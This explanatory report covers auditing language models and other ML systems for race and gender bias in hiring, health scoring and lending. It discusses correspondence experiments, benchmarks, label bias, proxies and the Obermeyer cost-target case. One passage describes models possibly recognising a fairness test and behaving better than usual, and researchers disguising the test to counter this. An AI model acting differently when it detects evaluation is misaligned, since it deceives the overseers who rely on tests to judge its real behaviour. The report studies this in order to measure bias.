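In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same applications. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 with both a CV and a recorded video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use AI to judge applicants, so they built a simple screening system themselves. A model received the job description, CV and interview transcript. It summarized the applicant and then gave scores from 1 to 5, the last of which was for whether to hire.

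They first ran an outcome audit of GPT-3.5's scores, but the impact ratio was inconclusive. When only a score of 5 counted as success, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. When a 4 was enough, White applicants did better, and when a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. The margins of error were also wide because some groups were small. Of the 801 applicants, about 80 were Hispanic and 312 were White. If a quarter of each group got the top score, chance alone could easily produce a ratio from 0.65 to 1.5, a range that includes both a clear failure of the four-fifths rule and a large advantage.

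For the correspondence experiment, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. From North Carolina's voter file, they chose 20 full names strongly typical of each combination. They also changed titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities. When they asked the models to identify the applicants' race and gender, the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time, although some weaker models often gave no usable answer.

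Gaebler and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, using releases available in July 2024. The models generally rated the women's versions a little higher than the men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions a little higher than the White ones. In their supplement, the researchers convert these differences into hiring rates. The gaps in hiring rates are a few percentage points, and are largest when an employer accepts only the highest scores.

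The pattern held in GPT-3.5 when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. It also held when they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, so the model was probably not matching teachers to pupils by race. They suspect that the pattern comes from training meant to correct bias, but their experiment does not test this.

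They also removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications and had GPT-3.5 score them again. The impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender from the remaining text almost as well as before, so removing names is not enough to conceal an applicant's race or gender from a language model.

### A preference for White names

Wilson and Caliskan, at the University of Washington, had reported a seemingly opposite result the year before. They tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A recruiter can use such a model to rank CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan put different first names on 554 real CVs, always with the surname Williams, and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations.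 For each occupation and model, they took the closest 10% of CVs and tested whether each group's names appeared equally often.

White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 comparisons. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they show how often Wilson and Caliskan could detect a gap but don't measure its size.

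The results depended heavily on the choice of names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in web text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were no more common than the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Part of the preference for White names may therefore have been a preference for common names, which would still disadvantage applicants with rare names, but for a different reason.

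Wilson and Caliskan could only estimate how familiar each name was to the three models. All three descend from Mistral-7B, whose training data are secret, so the researchers counted names in DOLMA, an open collection of text. A provenance record identifying Mistral's sources might have let them count names in text closer to the actual training data.

### Why the signs differ

| | Gaebler and colleagues | Wilson and Caliskan | Gao and colleagues |
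|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eleven chat models, up to 2024 | Three embedding models, 2024 | Fourteen chat models, 2023 to 2026 |
| Documents | Real teaching applications | Real-world CVs | Invented profiles for real entry-level jobs |
| Task | Write a summary, then score from 1 to 5 | Measure closeness to a job description | Answer yes or no |
| Names favoured | Non-White, slightly | White in most tests, but Black when names were equally common | White in the 2023 model; Black or neither in later ones |

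The type of model is one likely reason. Developers train chat models on people's preferences among replies, and often try to remove prejudice at that stage. Wilson and Caliskan report that their three embedding models were instead trained to place matching texts close together, and that one was also trained to predict the next word. If the underlying model had absorbed an association between White names and office jobs from the web, that training would be unlikely to remove it.

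Results also differ between older and newer models. Gao and colleagues used the same profiles and instructions for every model. Only GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured White names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. However, the study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that whole generation.

Age can't explain everything either, because GPT-3.5 also appears in Gaebler and colleagues' study, where it favoured women and non-White applicants. The two teams may have used different versions of it, and they gave it very different tasks. One team asked for a summary of a teacher's full application, and the other asked for a single word about a short profile. The direction of the same model's bias may well depend on the task.

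Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, add a further contrast. They asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions, and all five gave the male versions more, by 1% to 3%. Gao and colleagues found that most recent models favour women when choosing whom to call back. An employer who tested only callbacks could miss a pay gap in the other direction. (Some of Keita and colleagues' gap came from the wording of the CVs, which described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". With identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it played a senior expert.)

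The 2024 figures are out of date. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, profiles with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so it is weaker evidence about unusual applications.

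Search-style ranking may still be a problem. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then switched all of them to another name. The top candidate changed in 17% of trials with ten candidates and 45.5% of trials with 50. This shows that a detail irrelevant to the job can change which candidate ranks first, but it doesn't show an advantage for any group, since all the candidates shared each name.

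### Countries, companies and politicians

An auditor can swap other names too. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested models with the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task, each with a gap for a name and enough evidence to determine the correct label. One sentence describes a policy plan whose funding claims did not hold up when partners tried to check them. The correct label is "not credible", whether the gap contains Sweden or Algeria. The audit covered twelve tasks, three languages, sixteen models and four prompt styles, and produced 1.9 billion data points.

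To score a name in a sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues give each label a weight, positive for good labels and negative for bad ones, multiply it by the probability the model assigns to that label, and add up the results. They then compare the score with those of all the other names in the same sentence:

bias score = (score for this name − average score) / standard deviation of scores

Suppose "credible" has a weight of 1 and "not credible" a weight of −1. A model puts the chance of "credible" at 10% for Sweden and 4% for Algeria, giving scores of −0.80 and −0.92. If the average over all countries is −0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.04, Sweden's bias score is +2 and Algeria's is −1. The model still correctly labels both "not credible". A large bias score therefore shows that a model scores a name more favourably than average, but not that the name would change a decision.

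Average scores across many sentences were higher for Western countries than for the Global South, and higher for left-wing and centrist politicians than for right-wing ones. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that such differences may reflect knowledge of the world as well as prejudice, but they argue that the model shouldn't need that knowledge because the sentence already determines the answer.

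Machine-written sentences might produce patterns that don't occur in real text. To check, the researchers took real news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements, removed the names, and had GPT-5.1 rewrite any details that gave the subject away. They then calculated each name's score on the real and the synthetic sentences. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, so names that scored high on one set usually scored high on the other. This is good evidence about the order of the names but weaker evidence about the size of the differences between them, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if every score in one is double the matching score in the other. The model that wrote the synthetic sentences also edited the real ones, which may have made the two sets more alike.

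Larger models showed more bias. The average size of the scores, ignoring their sign, was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. That is a modest difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies, reduced bias, but by only 0.09 standard deviations. (The paper prints the same two averages for this result and for another one about languages, so the direction is safer to rely on than the amount.)

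Instruction tuning also left the order of the names mostly unchanged. In hiring, by contrast, later models often favour the groups that an older model disadvantaged. Developers may have worked harder to reduce bias about job applicants' race and sex than bias about countries' reputations. All sixteen models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

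### Scoring written answers

If the model writes a summary of each applicant instead of a score, the auditor has to convert the text into numbers before calculating any differences. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million summaries from four models. Each summary had three sentences of fact and one on how well the applicant suited the job. The researchers changed only the names and ran every request twice to separate the effect of a name from ordinary variation.

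Average length differed between groups by less than one word. Tone, scored from −1 to 1 by a program that rates how positive a text is, differed by no more than 0.01. To compare wording, the researchers divided the number of words two summaries shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Two summaries sharing 60 of 80 distinct words would score 0.75. Summaries of the same CV overlapped slightly less when the names differed than when the same name was run twice, so names had a small effect beyond chance.

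Nghiem and colleagues checked the summaries with a tool that estimates whether the CV supports each factual sentence. Support stayed high under every name. The judgements in each summary's fourth sentence varied more, mostly in a few extreme cases. When they had an AI model make hiring decisions from the summaries, some decisions changed with the name, but not consistently in any group's favour. An audit of group averages would miss these changes, but they are still unfair to an applicant who loses a job because of them.

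An auditor should also check whether the model is just repeating its input. Keita and colleagues found that written recommendations used more warm adjectives for women and fewer that suggested drive or leadership. Most of this difference followed the adjectives the researchers had put into the CVs, and it shrank sharply when they left those words out of the count.

Auditors need to count refusals and garbled replies separately. In Gaebler and colleagues' study, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable answer 25.7% of the time, and this happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones. If it failed mainly on weaker applications, dropping those cases would make the Asian average look too high. Refusals are also one reason auditors use names to signal race or gender. *What's in a Name?* (2024) notes that models such as GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt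 stated either one outright.

Auditors often use a second model as a judge because people can't read a million summaries, but the judge may be biased too. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) gave 19 models pairs of short biographies that differed only in the name, compared how often they answered yes to the same question about each, and found that the answers reflected racial stereotypes. If a biased judge marks down the summaries of Black applicants, the auditor may blame the model that wrote them. Removing names before the judge reads the text helps, as does having people score a sample without seeing the names.

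### Question-answering benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, is among the best known for social bias. A typical item describes two people, such as a young man and an old man trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks which was bad with technology. One version lacks the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds that information, and the right answer may then go against the stereotype.

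For the version without enough information, the bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite answers, divided by the total number of questions. If a model answers "can't tell" to 90 of 100 questions, picks the stereotyped person in 8 and picks the other person in 2, its score is (8 − 2) / 100, or 0.06. A model can therefore score near zero by answering "can't tell" to most questions. That is correct for these BBQ questions, but a recruiter who asks for a ranking wants an answer.

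Elbouanani and colleagues report criticism that rigid templates may not predict what a model does in real use. Keita and colleagues cite two studies that support this criticism. One found almost no bias in benchmark answers but clear bias in advice on salary negotiation, and the other found that models that pass explicit tests still show stereotypes when they compare two candidates. BBQ's questions are also public, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Although a bad BBQ score is a reason to worry about a model, the screening company would learn very little from a good score about its own use of one.

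### Class, prompts and recognisable tests

Besides race and sex, names suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues point out, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely points to only one attribute. If an auditor's Black names are common mainly in poorer families, the measured effect could be a reaction to class. Gaebler and colleagues allowed for a separate effect of each name, and their results barely changed. That rules out a few odd names as the cause, but not an association shared by the whole list. A better check would use names from each group whose bearers have similar incomes. Until someone does that, the auditor should describe the result as an effect of names, though the distinction matters less to an applicant, who loses the interview either way.

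Including a version with no name can reveal effects that a comparison between groups alone would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included one and found that a Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with any name than with none, whatever race or gender the name suggested.

Critics also object that short, artificial prompts are nothing like real hiring. Wording and realistic detail can both affect the results. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked models to divide aid money, and they gave more to people whose hardship had outside causes than to those who had caused their own. The typical difference was $165, but it rose to $381 when the prompt mentioned who was most deserving. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in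 favour of Black and female candidates. But Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions twice and found no measurable change in the racial gap. The company can settle the question for its own model by testing the exact prompt it uses on its own past applications, which outsiders can't do without access to that prompt.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under names from four racial groups, with ties allowed. The models tied them every time. When asked later what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those as fairness tests just as often, so the results don't show that they were hiding a preference.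 Identical applications deserve a tie, so this kind of test can't reveal what a model would do with a real mix of candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test. They varied the quality of the four applications and made each race appear equally often at each quality level and in each place on the list. Only 2% of the models' answers now described the request as a fairness test. In hiring, Black names still ranked no differently from White ones, to within about 0.06 of a place. Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 of a place, so an auditor who always put the same group first could have mistaken the effect of order for bias.

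A disguised test that finds no disparity may have missed a real one. To rule this out, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis found them. The analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.

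## Finding the cause: data, labels or objective

The screening company's model passed 40% of group A and 28% of group B. Suppose that 40% of the applicants in each group would do the job well, so the model passes too few applicants from group B. At least three faults would produce these figures.

The company may have trained the model on biased labels. Suppose 40% of group B are good workers, but managers underrated the 30% of those good workers who had studied abroad. A model that reproduces the ratings passes 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%, of group B.

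Or the ratings may be accurate, but the application form gives too little information about group B. Of the group's 500 applicants, 140 look strong on paper, and 110 of them would do well. The other 360 look ordinary, but 90 of them would also do well. A model that passes everyone with a better than even chance of doing well passes only the 140, which is again 28%.

The third possibility is a badly chosen target. The company may have trained the model to predict who would stay for two years. If the company gives group B more night shifts, perhaps 40% of group A and 28% of group B stay. The records are accurate and the model predicts retention well, but it penalises group B for the shifts the company assigned them.

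| Fault | Test that would reveal it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | New raters who don't know the workers' groups find that one in six of group B's "unsuitable" workers did the job well | Replace the labels |
| Uninformative inputs | The labels hold up, but the model makes more mistakes about group B however many examples it gets | Collect inputs that say more about group B |
| Badly chosen target | The labels hold up, but a model trained on another target passes a different mix of people | Change the target |

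Reweighting the data or moving the threshold could narrow the gap in all three cases but would not fix the fault that causes it. Buying more data of the same kind would not help in any of them.

Knowing what happened to each applicant afterwards isn't enough to identify the cause either. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two scenarios with different causal structures. In one, a detail such as the language an applicant speaks at home reveals the applicant's group but has no other connection with the outcome, so a fair score would ignore it. The other scenario calls for a different judgement about fairness, but the data on group, score and outcome can be identical in both, so no test that uses only those three can tell the scenarios apart.

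*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) makes the point more general: for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. Its examples come from medical imaging. Patients in one area may get scans later in their illness, a racial group may have more disease because it has worse access to care, or software that extracts diagnoses from written reports may work less well in some languages. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives similar examples for men's and women's chest X-rays, and concludes that a domain expert has to examine the cause of each disparity. There may also be no fault, since a perfect model would produce the same selection rates if only 28% of group B's applicants were suitable.

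### Why a biased model can pass its tests

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random before training. If managers underrated some of group B's good workers, those examples contain the same errors. Suppose the company had ratings for 500 people from group B, 140 of them good. The model's predictions match every rating, so its measured accuracy is 100%, as it is for group A. But 200 of the 500 would actually do well, and the model misses 60 of them. Its true accuracy for group B is 88%, and its true positive rate is 70%.

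*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) discusses a study of whether medical imaging models miss disease more often in some groups of patients. The study took its test data from random splits of the original datasets, so the test data shared any bias in the doctors' diagnoses. A model that had learned to underdiagnose a group might then show no disparity, which makes it hard to blame biased labels for the disparities the study reported.

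In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues (2018) tested six common fairness measures on data with faults they had added. Each person in the data had a score for how likely they were to sign up for a public service. To create label bias, the researchers labelled White people as likely to sign up if they scored at least 0.3, but Black people only if they scored at least 0.7. When the two groups had the same true rates, most of the measures detected the label bias. When the true rates differed, the label bias barely changed most of the measures, and all six indicated bias in the unaltered data. An auditor who doesn't know the true rates can't tell which situation applies.

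### Checking the labels

The most direct test is to relabel some examples. The company would sample perhaps 200 past workers from each group whom managers had rated unsuitable, remove names and other clues to their group, and give their work to new raters. If one in six of these ratings were wrong for group B, the new raters would find about 33 errors in that group and few or none in group A. The raters should also review some workers rated suitable, since managers may have overrated people too.

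A provenance record that identified the manager behind each rating would make this check easier. If most of the errors came from three managers out of twenty, the company could replace those managers' ratings and keep the rest. Methods that estimate the influence of single training examples could narrow the search further. Relabelling might not remove the bias if managers also gave group B worse assignments, because new raters would be judging worse work and could fairly give it the same low ratings.

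Relabelling doesn't help with people the company never hired. In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied an Asian lender that solved this problem by approving every applicant for a time. The loans averaged about $450, and the lender could see whether people its staff would normally have refused paid the money back. Hu and colleagues found that the staff's usual decisions favoured women, partly because of a lasting preference and partly because of a belief about how women repay, which weakened as the staff saw how each borrower behaved. In simulations without these biases, the lender approved more borrowers who would repay, especially men, and made more profit. The screening company could do something similar on a small scale by passing a few of its low-scoring applicants at random.

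### Too few examples or too little information

If the labels hold up, the next step is to find out why the model makes more mistakes about one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average error into three parts. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Bias (B), in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this report, is the error that arises because the typical trained model differs from the best possible one, for example because it is too simple. Variance (V) is the error that arises because a model trained on one sample of people differs from a model trained on another. The gap between two groups' errors is then

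gap = | (N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂) |

Each part has a different remedy: a more flexible model reduces bias, more examples reduce variance, and only new inputs reduce noise. If noise differs between the groups, a model without new inputs can close the gap only by predicting less well than it could for at least one group.

To separate variance from the rest, Chen and colleagues draw a learning curve for each group, which shows how the error falls as the number of training examples, n, rises. The curves usually follow

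error = α n^(−β) + δ

where α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the model is wrong about 12% of group A and 20% of group B. If it learned from only 400 people in group B, the curve might be 2/√n + 0.10, and 10,000 examples would bring the error down to 12%. If it already had 10,000, the curve might be 2/√n + 0.18, and no number of further examples would bring it below 18%. The company can distinguish the two cases with data it already has, by retraining the model on half of group B's examples. The error would rise to about 24% in the first case, but only to about 21% in the second.

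Chen and colleagues tried this on Adult, a set of 32,561 US census records often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. The gap in this miss rate shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, so it was partly due to a lack of data. The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. Curves fitted to the results at different training set sizes implied that a gap of about 8 points would remain even with unlimited data.

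Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the gap was unusually wide, to help them decide which inputs to add. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The gap may be wider among managers because "manager" covers jobs with very different pay. If so, recording narrower job titles might help. In a second test, which used the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, the error rate in predicting death among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

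The method has two large gaps. First, noise is hard to estimate when there are many inputs, and δ is hard to estimate because at realistic sample sizes most of the curve's shape comes from the part that is still falling. Second, Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis. If managers consistently underrated group B, the learning curve would fall smoothly towards zero as the model learned to copy their ratings. An auditor should therefore check the labels before trusting the curve.

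*No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that a disease can look different in different groups for biological reasons, which may make it harder to detect in one group. A gap in accuracy between groups may therefore not be a fault in the model, and is not by itself a meaningful measure of bias.

### A health score trained on cost

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and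 laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

They first compared the health of patients with equal scores and found that the same score corresponded to worse health in Black patients than in White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

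The software did not use race as an input, but its makers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared costs as well, and found almost no disparity. At the median score, Black patients' costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. The software was predicting costs as intended, and the fault lay in treating cost as a measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes may still have kept many Black patients from getting care.

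To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures, the study's most quoted, come from a simulation that used the patients' actual illnesses, which no model can know in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, to test a different target.

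| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group but made the prediction of cost less accurate. This is stronger evidence about the cause of the bias than the simulation, because only the target changed. Doctors had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

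Documentation alone had not exposed the fault. The Society of Actuaries had already published a comparison of ten such tools, including this one, that judged them by how well they predicted cost. Anyone who read it could have learned that cost was the industry's target, but Obermeyer and colleagues also needed health records to show that this target was wrong.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined cost with health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include improvements in a future version, but the 2019 paper does not report the result.

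In 2020, Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions*. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health models in use are biased. Comparing targets now takes less data, however. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a test called AEquity, which its developers applied to the same three targets. They report that 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available, were enough to identify the least biased one.

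### Biased labels and proxies

Missing examples, biased labels and proxies often occur together, so it's hard to tell from ordinary data which matters most. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added faults to the data deliberately. They took seven datasets, five of tabular records and two of medical images, and chose a disadvantaged group in each. (They used Adult twice, once for sex and once for marital status.) In some runs they removed part or all of that group from the training data, and in others they changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged because the same faults there could have masked the effects.

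They measured proxies by training a second model to predict group membership from the other inputs. The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a random member of the group a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the inputs reveal the group completely. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

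| Prediction task and grouping | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with original data | Gap with the group removed | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Local crime rate, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
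| Skin disease, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases. Changing the labels did far more damage, mostly where the other inputs revealed the group. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time, changing the labels had less effect.

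Jones and Glocker found the same pattern in medical images. They mislabelled 25% of the patients with a disease in one group as healthy, for eleven combinations of dataset and grouping. The mislabelling did statistically significant harm only where the images predicted the group with an AUC above 0.9. They explain this by writing the model's prediction as a weighted average:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

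Here y is the label, x the inputs and a the group. The last term is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group a. Suppose 1,000 people sent the screening company equally strong applications, 900 of them from group A and 100 from group B. All would do well, but managers labelled 30 of those from group B unsuitable. If the applications don't reveal the group, the model gives everyone a score of 0.97, because 970 of the 1,000 were labelled suitable, and everyone passes a threshold of 0.8. If they do reveal it, the model can learn a separate rule for group B and give its members 0.70, so none of them would pass.

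A small gap can also mean that results are worse for both groups. In the reoffending, employment and credit datasets, changing the disadvantaged group's labels also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate, because the model could not easily distinguish the two groups.

The result on missing examples is easy to overstate. If inputs relate to outcomes in much the same way in both groups, a model can learn about one group from the other. Where the relationship differs, as with the blood measure HbA1c, leaving a group out could do much more harm. Chen and colleagues' finding that more data helped on the Adult dataset doesn't contradict the result, because they enlarged the whole training set. Removing 80% of the women would still leave over a thousand women and all the men. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend using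 scarce, carefully labelled data about a disadvantaged group for testing rather than training.

They also suggest that leaving a group out of the training data entirely may be better when its labels are biased. When 20% of the group's labels were changed, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight cases. In five of those six, the improvement was smaller than the typical variation between runs, so this is weak grounds for excluding a group.

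When the proxies are strong, an auditor needs to know which input to investigate. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) presents a way to find groups for which one input has unusual influence on the predictions. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the number of previous offences had far more influence than usual for a group made up largely of Native American and African American men. Police may treat these men differently, so that the same behaviour leaves a longer record, or previous offences may really predict more for them. The method identifies the input to investigate, but an auditor still has to find out how the police created the records.

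### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose that a dataset's makers publish a Data Bias Profile of three numbers with it. The first measures underrepresentation as the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. The second measures proxies as the AUC for predicting the group. The third measures label bias as how much worse a model separates favourable from unfavourable labels when the disadvantaged group is involved. It is the average of two differences in AUC, one for comparisons within each group and one for comparisons between groups.

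Anyone with the dataset and its group labels can calculate all three without a separate, unbiased test set. When Ceccon and colleagues added faults to datasets, each number generally rose with the fault it was meant to detect and stayed steady with the others. The profile also helped predict which correction would work. The Adult dataset, grouped by marital status, had strong proxies and signs of label bias, and dropping its strongest proxy greatly reduced the disparities. The employment data had little of either, and dropping a proxy hardly changed anything.

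The profile covers only three faults and two groups at a time, and has no thresholds separating mild from serious bias. Its label bias value barely changed on the reoffending data. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to distinguish distorted data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

The label number could also miss the bias in the screening company's ratings. In the experiments, every favourable label in the disadvantaged group had the same chance of changing, which made the labels harder to predict. But the company's managers underrated a recognisable set of people, those who had trained abroad. If a model could predict those ratings perfectly for both groups, the number would be zero. Conversely, if the applications contained less information about group B, the number would rise even if every label was correct. The profile is therefore a useful addition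 to a datasheet, but it can't replace a record of who assigned the labels and how.

### How wrong the labels would have to be

An auditor who can't check the labels can still work out how much errors in them would matter. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called causal sensitivity analysis. The auditor draws a diagram of how the recorded data could differ from the truth, for example because the label depends on group membership as well as on performance. The auditor then sets a limit on the error, such as "at most 5% of labels are wrong", and adds any other known information. A program then finds the lowest and highest values of the disparity that fit both the data and these assumptions. Repeating this with higher limits shows how large an error would overturn the conclusion.

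The screening company's recorded true positive rate is 100% in both groups. Suppose group A's labels are correct but up to 5% of group B's 500 labels are wrong. In the worst case, 25 people labeled "unsuitable" were suitable, and the model passed 140 of 165 suitable people, or 85%. The true gap could be from 0 to 15 points. If 12% of the labels could be wrong, the gap could be as high as 30 points, which is the actual gap if managers underrated everyone who trained abroad.

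Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers often use to study fairness, looking for poor labels, missing people and policies that affect the outcome, such as a bank charging some borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. In a test on the Adult dataset, allowing for 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people meant the data could no longer rule out the largest possible disparity. Differences in selection rates, which need no labels, were the most robust measure.

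The limits depend on what the auditor assumes about errors in the labels. In the COMPAS data, the label records whether the authorities caught someone reoffending. Assuming that the only errors are undetected crimes gives different limits from assuming that the only errors are false convictions. Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with few assumptions, so that the auditor can see which of the later ones affect the result most. The limits describe the worst case, so a wide range is a reason to collect better labels rather than evidence of bias.

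### When causes interact

When an auditor finds two faults, there may be no single answer to how much of the gap each one caused. In the example of the 1,000 equally strong applications, group B fails only because managers mislabelled some of its members and the applications reveal who belongs to it. Everyone would pass if the company corrected the labels, or if it kept them but removed every sign of group membership. Each fault therefore accounts for the whole gap if the auditor measures the effect of removing it, but for none of the gap if the auditor measures the effect it would have alone. The auditor could assign half the gap to each fault, but that split would be a convention and wouldn't show what caused the gap.

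It is more useful to measure how the gap changes after each correction, alone and in combination. With three suspected faults, that means training eight versions of the model. The screening company could probably do this in a day, but training eight versions of a large language model from scratch would be far too expensive for most auditors.

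## Tracing a language model's skew to its training

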